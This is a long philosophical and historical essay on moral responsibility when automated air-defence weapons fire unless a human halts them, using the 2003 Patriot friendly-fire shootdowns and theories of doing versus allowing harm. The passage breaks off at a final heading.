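# Moral responsibility when a weapon fires unless a human stops it

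## Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

Some weapon systems can find a target and attack it unless a person stops them. They reverse an older practice, in which a person had to approve each attack. Armed forces have had such systems since the early 1970s, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Philosophers, engineers and diplomats disagree about how this reversal affects the moral responsibility of the people who build these weapons, order their use and watch over them. The difference is easy to see in Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system that the US Army has fielded since 1984, because the same equipment can either wait for a person's approval or fire unless a person stops it.

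Suppose Patriot's radar picks up an object coming towards a base. The object becomes a *track*, something a sensor follows and the system tries to identify, and the computer classifies it as a ballistic missile. The crew in the control station add what they know from other sources. They ask whether the object is hostile and whether their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when they may shoot, allow an attack. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the procedure up to this point is the same in both settings. The paper is a memoir and critique by an engineering psychologist who had by then worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years.

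In the semi-automatic setting, the operator must authorise the *engagement*, meaning the use of a weapon against a particular target, from the decision to fire to the impact. If she does nothing, because she is unsure, distracted or still reading the screen, the system does not launch a missile. In the automatic setting, it launches one if she does nothing. She can still abort the missile in flight, but once that chance has passed, she can no longer stop it.

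Whether the operator's inaction does harm depends on whether the computer is right. If the object is a missile, inaction is harmful only in the semi-automatic setting, where the missile gets through to the base. If it is a friendly aircraft, inaction is harmful only in the automatic setting, where the weapon fires and kills the pilot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries did shoot down two friendly aircraft.

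### The modes and their names

A weapon is in *approval mode* when it fires only if a human authorises it, and in *veto mode* when it fires unless a human halts it. The person who watches a weapon in veto mode and can halt it is its *supervisor*. The *veto window* lasts from when the system selects a target until the last moment a halt still works. Patriot's window stays open for a while after launch because its missiles can be aborted in flight. A weapon may also run with no supervisor, so that nobody can call off an attack.

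Most of the literature uses other names for these weapons. Several of the names refer to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting that ends in a shot.

| Setting | If the human does nothing | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | The weapon holds fire | Human in the loop; semi-automatic mode; management by consent |
| Veto mode | The weapon fires | Human on the loop; automatic mode; management by exception; supervisory control |
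| No supervisor | The weapon fires and nobody can halt it | Human out of the loop; full autonomy |

Official definitions vary, but the philosopher Miller (2025) uses the same categories as the table. He asks whether the weapon needs a human decision and, if not, whether a human can override it. He adds that the category names may describe either a weapon's design or how it is used at a given time, since a weapon that can run unsupervised can also run in approval mode. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override if they could include one.

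The ability to override a weapon may give its crew little control in practice. Patriot's automatic setting is mostly all-or-nothing, and the crew has few chances to influence how the computer conducts an engagement. Hawley concludes from his years with the system that an automated weapon in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, whether a weapon is in veto mode or effectively has no supervisor depends as much on the crew as on the equipment.

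### Why veto mode exists

The case for veto mode is mostly about time. Hawley, who generally criticizes how the Army used Patriot's automatic setting, accepts that the steps of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too fast for a human to take part in each one. The problem is worse in a saturation attack, where many missiles arrive together and operators who must approve each shot could fall behind and lose the battle. Supervisors who distrust the machine and interfere too often could also lose it, so using the veto freely doesn't guarantee a good outcome either.

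Patriot inherited its automatic setting from Safeguard, an American system against long-range nuclear missiles that was deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's crew had given the go-ahead, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a weapon meant to meet the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many other kinds of air traffic, where the chance of mistaking one object for another is much greater. For that reason, the Army's guidance in 1984 was to leave the automatic setting off. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the Army came to rely on it. Warships also carry automatic defences. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British disarmament organisation Article 36, cites the Phalanx gun as an example of ship-mounted anti-missile systems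 that attack when they detect set indicators of a valid target.

Miller divides the situations grouped under "too little time" by what the supervisor can manage within the veto window. Sometimes she has enough time and information to judge every engagement, and her veto then works much like an approval. In a mass attack by aircraft, she cannot judge each target, but she can judge whether to let the defence begin and whether to break it off. Miller holds that morality does not require a separate judgement for each attacker in this case, though he concedes the risk that the machine mistakes an ally's aircraft for an enemy's. His hardest case has a single attacker with civilians close by. The supervisor can physically press the switch, but she has no time to reach the informed view that the danger to the civilians requires.

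Miller thinks veto mode can be justified even in that last case, depending on what is at stake. He also assumes that commanders ought to prefer approval mode where it is adequate. So the argument from time supports using veto mode against a salvo of ballistic missiles, but not leaving it on when the only traffic is slow enough for someone to check.

### Meaningful human control

Much of the argument about such weapons concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase from arms control. In *Killer Robots*, Article 36 called on the British government to commit to such control "over individual attacks". It listed three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system proposes an object as a target, and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack by a "positive action". Those who assess the information and carry out the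 attack must be accountable for the result.

Veto mode seems to fail the requirement of a positive action, since the supervisor contributes to a particular launch only by doing nothing. But that depends largely on what counts as one attack. Article 36 allowed that a single attack may include several target objects, so a commander who switches a battery to automatic for ten minutes, against one salvo, has arguably taken a positive action that starts one attack. That reading would be hard to apply to a battery that stays in automatic for weeks, and Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration.

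Approval mode can provide as little human control as a veto that nobody uses. Article 36 (2015) argued in a later briefing that control must amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The United States, which prefers to speak of human judgement, has made nearly the same point. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively approves whatever strikes the system recommends exercises little if any judgement.

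Heather Roff worked on the concept of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, who coined the phrase. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argues that such control consists of the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force, including who may delegate what to whom, rather than of a person physically operating the weapon. She points out that nobody has physical control of an arrow once it has left the bow. This is a fair point about weapons in general, though her opponents can cite the words "positive action" in the 2013 text. Roff also reports that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table, which may partly explain why its content stayed so loose.

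Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make the most developed attempt to supply that content in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They widen "process" to include machines and the people who run them, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

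They call one of them *tracking*. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that if the facts had differed in a way that matters morally, its behaviour would have differed too. Their illustration is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very accurately, but did so by reacting to the snow in the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. For the Patriot track, the test is whether the battery would have held its fire if the object had been a friendly aircraft. Because the system includes its operators, a supervisor can supply some of the responsiveness that the computer lacks, but only if they would notice the mistake and halt the engagement.

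*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs, programs, deploys or operates the system is in a position both to understand its capabilities and possible effects and to see that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon could fail this condition without any ill will, because no single person meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it properly, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

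Neither condition requires a human decision just before each launch, and the two philosophers say explicitly that control does not need one. A weapon in veto mode can therefore meet their conditions, and so in principle can a weapon with no supervisor, although they doubt that commanders currently understand such systems well enough. An attack can also be wrong even when the weapon is under meaningful control. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is culpable because of that control.

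### What it means to be responsible

If a Patriot in veto mode shoots down a friendly aircraft, saying that someone was responsible can mean several things. Miller begins with *causal responsibility*, which belongs to whatever brought the outcome about, including a volcano or a computer. *Moral responsibility* concerns actions and outcomes that matter morally, and only human beings bear it. *Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with an assigned post, such as the supervisor's duty to halt a wrong engagement. The law assigns *legal responsibility* to people, often because of such posts, and its requirements vary. Strict liability requires little more than a causal link, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

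A supervisor may have had a duty to halt the engagement but no means of knowing that it was wrong. If she did not halt it, she failed to do what her post existed for, but it does not follow that she deserves blame.

Miller also distinguishes forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility. Before the engagement, the supervisor has a duty to act if the need arises. Afterwards, people ask whether she did, and she is responsible if she failed in a duty she actually had. Miller treats being responsible and being blameworthy as different concepts even then. Forward-looking responsibility matters a great deal for veto mode because an institution can create it. When an army assigns someone to watch a weapon, she acquires a new duty, which Miller holds can be moral as well as official.

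In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes the much-debated argument that there may be nobody left to blame when a machine picks the target. An autonomous weapon might kill people in a way that would count as a war crime if a soldier had done it. Sparrow argues that the choice was not the designers', because they built the machine to choose for itself, and that nobody can punish the machine. The commanding officer could be made to answer for the deaths, but Sparrow objects that this would sometimes make officers entirely responsible for things they could not control. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the passage containing this objection the classic statement of the argument. On this argument, there is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody can fairly hold any human responsible. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons, because a just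 way of fighting requires that someone answer for unjustified killing.

Miller doubts that there is a gap in moral responsibility. He holds that people who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are responsible for what it does, and that its designers, makers and operators may share that responsibility. He grants that there may be a gap in law or regulation, and suggests that institutions can close it by redesigning roles. Adding a supervisor with a veto seems to be such a redesign, since it gives an identifiable person the duty to prevent a wrong launch. But Sparrow's objection about the officer can also apply to the supervisor. If she could not have told that the launch was wrong, or had no time to act, blaming her would fill the gap but treat her unfairly.

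There is some reason to worry about this. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces as giving operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or does without checking it adequately.

Veto mode therefore raises two questions about the person at the screen. The first is whether letting the missile go counts as killing, as failing to prevent a death, or as something in between. The second is what she would need, in time, information, training and authority, before anyone could fairly hold her responsible for not stopping it.

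## The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The crew of one battery seem to have decided to fire on a British Tornado. In the other shootdown, missiles launched at a US Navy F-18 after an order that was not meant as an order to fire, and nobody aborted them in flight. The two shootdowns are therefore the closest comparison in the history of these weapons between approving a wrong launch and failing to stop one.

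Patriot batteries in that war were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to a review of the system's performance by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. So a battery would fire on an aircraft only if its computer or its crew had misidentified the aircraft as a missile.

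### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq early on 23 March, local time, and the pilot had just begun his descent. An American Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.

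The battery sent the track an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) named them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

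The computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, rather than on those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. Patriot also treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew's IFF query therefore gave them little independent evidence, because the missing reply had already contributed to the computer's error.

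The crew had few other sources of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact with battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

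The board described this isolation as "autonomous" operation, and FlightGlobal reported that the system was in "autonomous mode". The term means that a battery is working without its headquarters, whichever setting its weapons are in.

Whether the crew approved the launch is harder to establish than most retellings suggest, because the Ministry of Defence did not say which setting the Patriot system was on. The wording of its summary points to approval. The ministry wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and had a minute to decide "whether to engage", and it considered what would have happened if they had "delayed firing". People would normally write this way about a crew who had to act before the missile could launch.

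Some evidence suggests that the launch was automatic. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic", and Hawley implies that automatic mode was in general use before the Tornado was lost. But he also specifies that the batteries in the F-18 incident were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If that setting covered only ballistic missiles, a track classified as an anti-radiation missile would still have needed the crew's consent. It seems likely that the crew approved the launch, though the public record does not establish this.

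The crew probably gave their approval without much thought. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early" and trust the system, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The RAF board judged that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, so any such alarm was false. The crew could not have known that in the war's first days, but the people who set the criteria could at least have fitted them to the weapons Iraq had, as the board thought they should have.

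The board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot and its use, and the rest concerned the aircraft's IFF, its route and the instructions to aircrew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated separately. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined. That finding is compatible with the British criticisms, because the crew could have followed the rules carefully even if the rules were bad.

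### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders looked for a way to keep Patriot from firing too readily. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot. In effect, they required human approval for a weapon set to fire unless a human stopped it.

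On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command post that coordinated the batteries, and the command post designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

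At the battalion's command post, the tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode and the computer had already classified an object as a ballistic missile, so only the launchers' standby status was preventing them from firing. Once they returned to ready, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

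With the batteries in automatic and the launchers in standby, the order to make the launchers ready authorised them to fire. The director wrongly believed that a human still had to make another decision first. In approval mode, the same order would have been harmless.

Central Command's wording fits this explanation, though some press coverage made it less clear. The Washington Post wrote that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC report on NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command's summary directly. In that version, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", after which two missiles launched. Central Command added that the soldiers had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how.

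The F-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and reported them by radio. He tried to evade the missiles. His father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

The accounts differ about what the radars had detected. Central Command and the Defense Science Board held that the system had mistaken the F-18 for a missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had fitted the system to its users, gave the same explanation. Ten years later, Hawley said instead that there had been no missile and that electromagnetic interference had produced the track. In this account, the interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F-18 nearby. He does not believe that the launch crew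 knew for certain what they had hit.

His later version would explain how operators could take an aircraft for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left open. It would also make the agreement between the two batteries weaker evidence that the track was real, since interference might have misled both radars in the same way. Under this version, a director taking a "second look" would have needed to notice that the track corresponded to nothing at all, which is a different task from recognising a friendly aircraft.

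### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board held that even after the launch, there was enough evidence for the director to abort the missiles. Hawley considers this obvious hindsight bias and the reprimand unwarranted. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the command climate and a widespread but mistaken faith in the system's reliability had reinforced that training.

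It is unclear whether the reprimand was ever issued. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want them punished.

The board's recommendation rests on a demanding view of the duty to halt. On this view, the director's job included stopping wrong engagements, and that duty lasted as long as an abort was possible. If the evidence was sufficient, failing to act on it was a breach, whatever the director had learned to expect from the machine. According to Hawley, the board faulted the failure to terminate the engagement rather than the order that set off the launch, possibly because the director had not meant to fire, whereas the duty to halt applied however the launch had come about.

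That view is fair only if the director could actually have used the veto. White had less than ten seconds between seeing the missiles and being hit. In roughly that time, the director would have had to realise that an order to prepare had caused a launch, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort through. This looks close to impossible. However, the board's reports are classified, so it had evidence that outsiders lack, and it may have known of something on the screens that made the mistake plain.

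Hawley makes two separate objections. The first is that the criticism relies on hindsight. Signs that look obvious once everyone knows an F-18 was there may have been faint when two batteries were reporting a missile. The second, about training, would hold even if the evidence had been clear. It assumes that an army cannot fairly blame someone for failing to question a machine it taught them to trust. On this view, the duty to halt depends on the institution first making its supervisors able to carry it out.

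His 2007 review gives the argument about training considerable support. Operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, in the batteries and at battalion level. Hawley traces the crews' shortcomings to decisions that concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and he assigns most of the responsibility to people other than the operators.

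The Army board described Patriot as "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard", and complained that training emphasised rote drills over judgement. These criticisms are consistent with a recommendation to reprimand an individual for poor judgement only if the board expected more of a tactical director than of an ordinary crew member, or thought the evidence was clear enough for even a badly trained person to act on.

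The appeal to training is a weaker excuse for overlooking that the batteries were in automatic mode. This is a basic fact about the weapons under a director's control, and a director can establish it long before any track appears. If nobody had told the director, or if training had never explained how standby and automatic mode worked together, the fault again lies with the institution. If the director knew and forgot, or could easily have checked, the director may deserve more of the blame personally. But that blame would be for giving the order, and the board wanted a reprimand for the failure to abort.

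Hawley also has a stake in the dispute. In 1992 he warned about automation in air defence command and control in an unpublished paper, and one of the Army's lead investigators told him after the war that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". He wrote the warning eleven years before the shootdowns, so it can't be hindsight, and it strengthens the case against those who ignored it. But it is weak evidence of what the director could have seen on a particular night in April, because someone can foresee a type of accident without being able to recognise it as it unfolds.

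### Two engagements in eleven

Two of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) that American Patriot units carried out in the war were against friendly aircraft. Hawley reports that this rate led Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, to ask for a study of the human causes alongside the official inquiries.

The figure counts targets that American units attacked, not missiles fired, so the two interceptors launched at the F-18 count as one engagement. In the other nine, the units successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles. This matches Central Command's tally in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, which also reports that the batteries did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were predicted to land.

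*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives a higher rate of 25 per cent, or three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. It includes an incident in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar had locked on to him. Patriot launched nothing in that incident, so 18 per cent is the better measure of how often it attacked the wrong target when it fired.

The 18 per cent error rate is a poor guide to the future because it comes from only eleven engagements, and it depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 batteries watching so much traffic may have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very small chance of error could produce a shootdown. A pilot would care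 about the risk per flight, but the 18 per cent is more useful to a supervisor deciding whether to let the system fire. She would have good reason to doubt a system that was wrong in two of its eleven engagements, even if it had correctly ignored thousands of other aircraft.

### Combined failures, and the Air Force's remedy

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. It attributed the friendly-fire incidents to complex chains of events, often with too little data to establish the exact causes, and identified three shortfalls. One was that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed this weakness long before, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Another was that air defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".

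The remaining shortfall was in how crews operated Patriot. The protocol was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile engagements among those 41,000 friendly sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each engagement. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

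Ding thinks inquiries of this kind start too late in the weapon's history. He argues that the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the software in a fixed sequence that left operators' feedback until the design was nearly complete. By the time anyone tested whether crews could handle the tasks the computer left to them, it was too late to change the basic design. His account matches Hawley's complaint about military procurement and would help explain why a known weakness could survive for so long.

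The Air Force acted faster and more bluntly. Patriot units operate under its control, and after the F-18 shootdown it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically authorised the shot. Under that rule, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would not have been allowed to fire on their own judgement, and an order about launchers should not have been enough to start an attack.

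The restriction meant that Patriot could no longer reliably do its main job, because a battery often has too little time to get outside permission before it must engage a ballistic missile. Hawley concludes that the decision effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". This was a serious risk, since the coalition feared that Iraq's missiles might carry chemical warheads. Patriot did not fire again during the war, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down, so we cannot tell from the war whether the restriction was wise. The Air Force still held engagement authority for Patriot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

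The Army eventually found a less drastic replacement for the standby arrangement. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, 2011), published in Armed Forces Journal, describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but operators now release a missile by explicitly consenting to fire. A director should therefore no longer be able to give that consent while intending only to get ready.

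### What approval added

If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did approve the launch, a human decision immediately before firing was not enough to protect the aircrew. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) propose three conditions for meaningful control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its weaknesses, have an adequate grasp of the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of trusting it too much. The Patriot crew fell short on all three. They had a poor picture of the airspace, little training in false alarms and a habit of trust that the Army had encouraged, so their approval would have added hardly any information that the computer lacked.

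The choice of mode could still matter. A crew in approval mode can prevent a launch by hesitating, and the RAF board thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. In the F-18 incident, hesitation could help only until the director gave the order. After that, any further hesitation let the missiles get closer to White. By teaching crews to engage early, the Army largely gave up the protection that hesitation offers in approval mode.

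Two incidents cannot isolate the effect of the mode. A dead transponder and missing radio equipment contributed to the Tornado's loss, and the F-18's loss may have begun with a track that matched no real object. The director in the F-18 case gave an order without realising it would launch the missiles, and then did not stop them, so the launch was not purely a failure to intervene. Article 36's requirement of a "positive action" would have little value if that order satisfied it. The person acting must also know that the action will fire the weapon.

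## Is letting the launch go ahead a way of killing?

Faulty equipment, poor training and a misunderstood order all contributed to the shootdowns of 2003, so it is hard to tell from them how the mode alone affects a person's responsibility. A hypothetical case can keep everything else the same. Suppose an officer supervises an air defence battery beside a base in wartime. An aircraft is flying towards the base and does not answer radio calls, and the computer classifies it as hostile. Its height and speed would also fit an airliner. A careful officer would notice this, though she could not be sure what the aircraft was. It is in fact an airliner, and the battery's missile kills everyone on board.

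The story has five versions:

- (A) The battery is in approval mode. The officer decides that the track is hostile and approves the launch.
- (B) The battery is in veto mode, which she switched on herself at the start of her shift. With the same evidence, she again decides that the track is hostile, and she does not halt the launch.
- (C) The battery is in veto mode, but she is attending to another track and does not look at this one before the veto window closes.
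- (D) As in B, she decides not to press the halt button. Unknown to her, a wire has come loose behind it, and pressing it would have done nothing.
- (E) As in B, except that a colleague switched on veto mode and she took over the console afterwards.

In version A, she kills the passengers. She did not set out to kill civilians, and she may not deserve blame if her evidence was good enough, but few people would say that she merely let them die. In the other versions, she does nothing to the airliner, and it is much less clear how to describe her part in the deaths.

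### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a view philosophers call the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, introduces it with a mountain rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the other two will die. It seems permissible to drive on. Suppose instead that the boulder is blocking the road, and she can only get through by pushing it onto the third man. That does not seem permissible, although one man dies and two live in both cases. Woollard thinks that anyone who gives up the doctrine must either permit people to kill to protect their own projects or require them to make constant sacrifices to save strangers.

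The modern debate began in 1967, when Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in the harm. Someone does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Someone allows harm by failing to stop a sequence already under way, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. Removing an obstacle takes an action, so on Foot's account a person can allow harm by acting as well as by doing nothing.

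On Foot's account, the officer in A starts the sequence when she approves the launch. One might object that she only removed an obstacle, since the computer had already picked the target and only the lack of her consent was holding the missile back. But the same could be said of almost any shooting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Jonathan Schaffer points out that pulling the trigger of many guns works by removing a barrier. Samuel Rickless follows Foot in treating the removal of barriers as allowing, but he holds that a hangman who opens a trapdoor starts the sequence that kills the condemned man, because nothing was threatening the man before the hangman pulled the lever. The passengers were likewise in no danger from the battery until the officer consented.

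The officer also could not defend herself by showing that the airliner was doomed anyway. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin watches, ready to fire if the first one hesitates. The first assassin has obviously killed the victim. Woollard concludes that people can do harm without affecting whether it occurs. In version A, the officer who approves the launch has therefore killed the passengers, even if a neighbouring battery would have shot them down a moment later.

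Warren Quinn drew the line differently in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). On his view, a person does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is an inaction. The rescue worker who drives past the trapped man is acting, but her driving contributes to his death only by explaining why she did not free him. In every version except A, the officer's most direct contribution is not pressing the halt button, so she seems to allow the deaths. But Quinn made an exception for machines that serve someone's purposes, and it fits veto mode closely.

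### Quinn's train

You are on a train, hurrying to save five people who will soon die without your help. You have just taken over from the driver, who has left the cab. The train is on automatic control and will keep going if you do nothing, but you can brake. You see someone trapped on the track ahead. If you don't brake, the train will kill him.

Quinn holds that you kill this person if you sit still, because you want the train to keep going so that you can reach the five. You intend the movement that causes his death, though not the death itself. Quinn therefore counts your failure to brake as positive agency, his term for doing harm, and holds that it needs as strong a justification as running someone over yourself.

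He contrasts this with a train on which an explosion has wounded five passengers. You set the train to run by itself and go back to treat them. Then you learn that someone is trapped on the track far ahead, and that you cannot both stop the train in time and save the wounded. If you stay with the wounded, you let the trapped person die but do not kill him. You don't need the train to keep moving, and you would be just as happy if the brakes came on by accident.

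So it matters whether an accidental stop would frustrate the person's purpose. It would for the officer in B, because she has decided that the track is hostile and wants the missile to hit it. If the missile failed, she would look for another launcher. The battery acts for her as the train acts for its passenger, so on Quinn's account she kills the people in the airliner even though she does nothing. She would not have killed them knowingly, which affects how much she is to blame but not whether she killed them.

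The same verdict applies to the officer in E. In Quinn's example, the person at the brake has only just taken over from the driver, and Quinn adds that it makes no difference whether she is the driver, is standing in for the driver or merely has access to a brake. So an officer who inherits a battery in veto mode, and lets the missile go because she wants it to hit, has also killed the passengers.

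Quinn's test produces an odd result for a more timid officer, who suspects that the track is an airliner but is afraid to overrule the computer. She does not want the missile to hit, so on Quinn's account she merely allows the deaths. Yet her conduct seems worse than that of the officer who honestly took the track for an enemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Quinn's reply. His distinction concerns how much it takes to justify a harm, while blame for an unjustified harm depends much more on the person's motive and the harm they expected. He compares the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override that right more easily than other citizens can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by another citizen. The timid officer can therefore be more blameworthy for letting people die than her colleague is for killing them.

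### A harm that others set in motion

Many people will find Quinn's verdict on E too harsh, because the officer at the console only failed to prevent a harm that others had started. A colleague switched the mode on, the computer picked the target and the weapon fired.

On Foot's account, "it makes all the difference" whether we start the sequence that kills people or allow it to continue. Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, restates the account in what she considers its best form, on which people bring about an outcome only if their behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to it. She later added that the mere fact that someone did *not* do something is normally a background condition for the sequence, not part of it. In E, the sequence runs from the colleague's switch through the computer's classification to the missile and the airliner. The officer's failure to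 press the button is a background condition, so on this account she allows the deaths.

Jonathan Bennett proposed a different test that gives the same answer. He asks whether most of the ways the person could have moved would have led to the harm. In approval mode, almost anything the officer did except approve would have spared the airliner. In veto mode, almost anything except pressing the halt button would have let the missile launch. By Bennett's test, she does harm in A and allows it in B and E.

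But the test gives too much importance to how the button works. Suppose the army made the button so sensitive that the slightest movement at the console aborted the launch. The missile would then fly only if the officer sat perfectly still, and under Bennett's test she would kill the passengers by sitting still. It is hard to believe that an engineer could turn letting die into killing by fitting a more sensitive button. Quinn made the same objection with the case of a man who must stay motionless for dust to settle, close an electric circuit and set off a bomb. Bennett answered that people underrate what someone can do by keeping still, because stillness rarely brings about anything of interest.

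Foot's account also excuses the supervisor less than it first appears to. Foot held that not every omission counts as allowing. An actor who fails to turn up, she wrote, generally spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. The performance depended on him because he had a part in it, and a supervisor in veto mode arguably has a part too. If the crew understand an engagement as something the computer proposes and the supervisor accepts by staying silent, her silence is one of the steps by which the battery fires. If they think of the halt button as an emergency brake that nobody expects to use, her silence means very little.

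*The New Trolley Problem* argues that how the distinction applies to driverless cars depends partly on how we conceive of the car's behaviour and partly on what people expect of its makers, programmers and owners, neither of which is settled yet. An army can settle some of this for its own weapons by telling supervisors what it means if they don't intervene.

### Whether the difference has any weight

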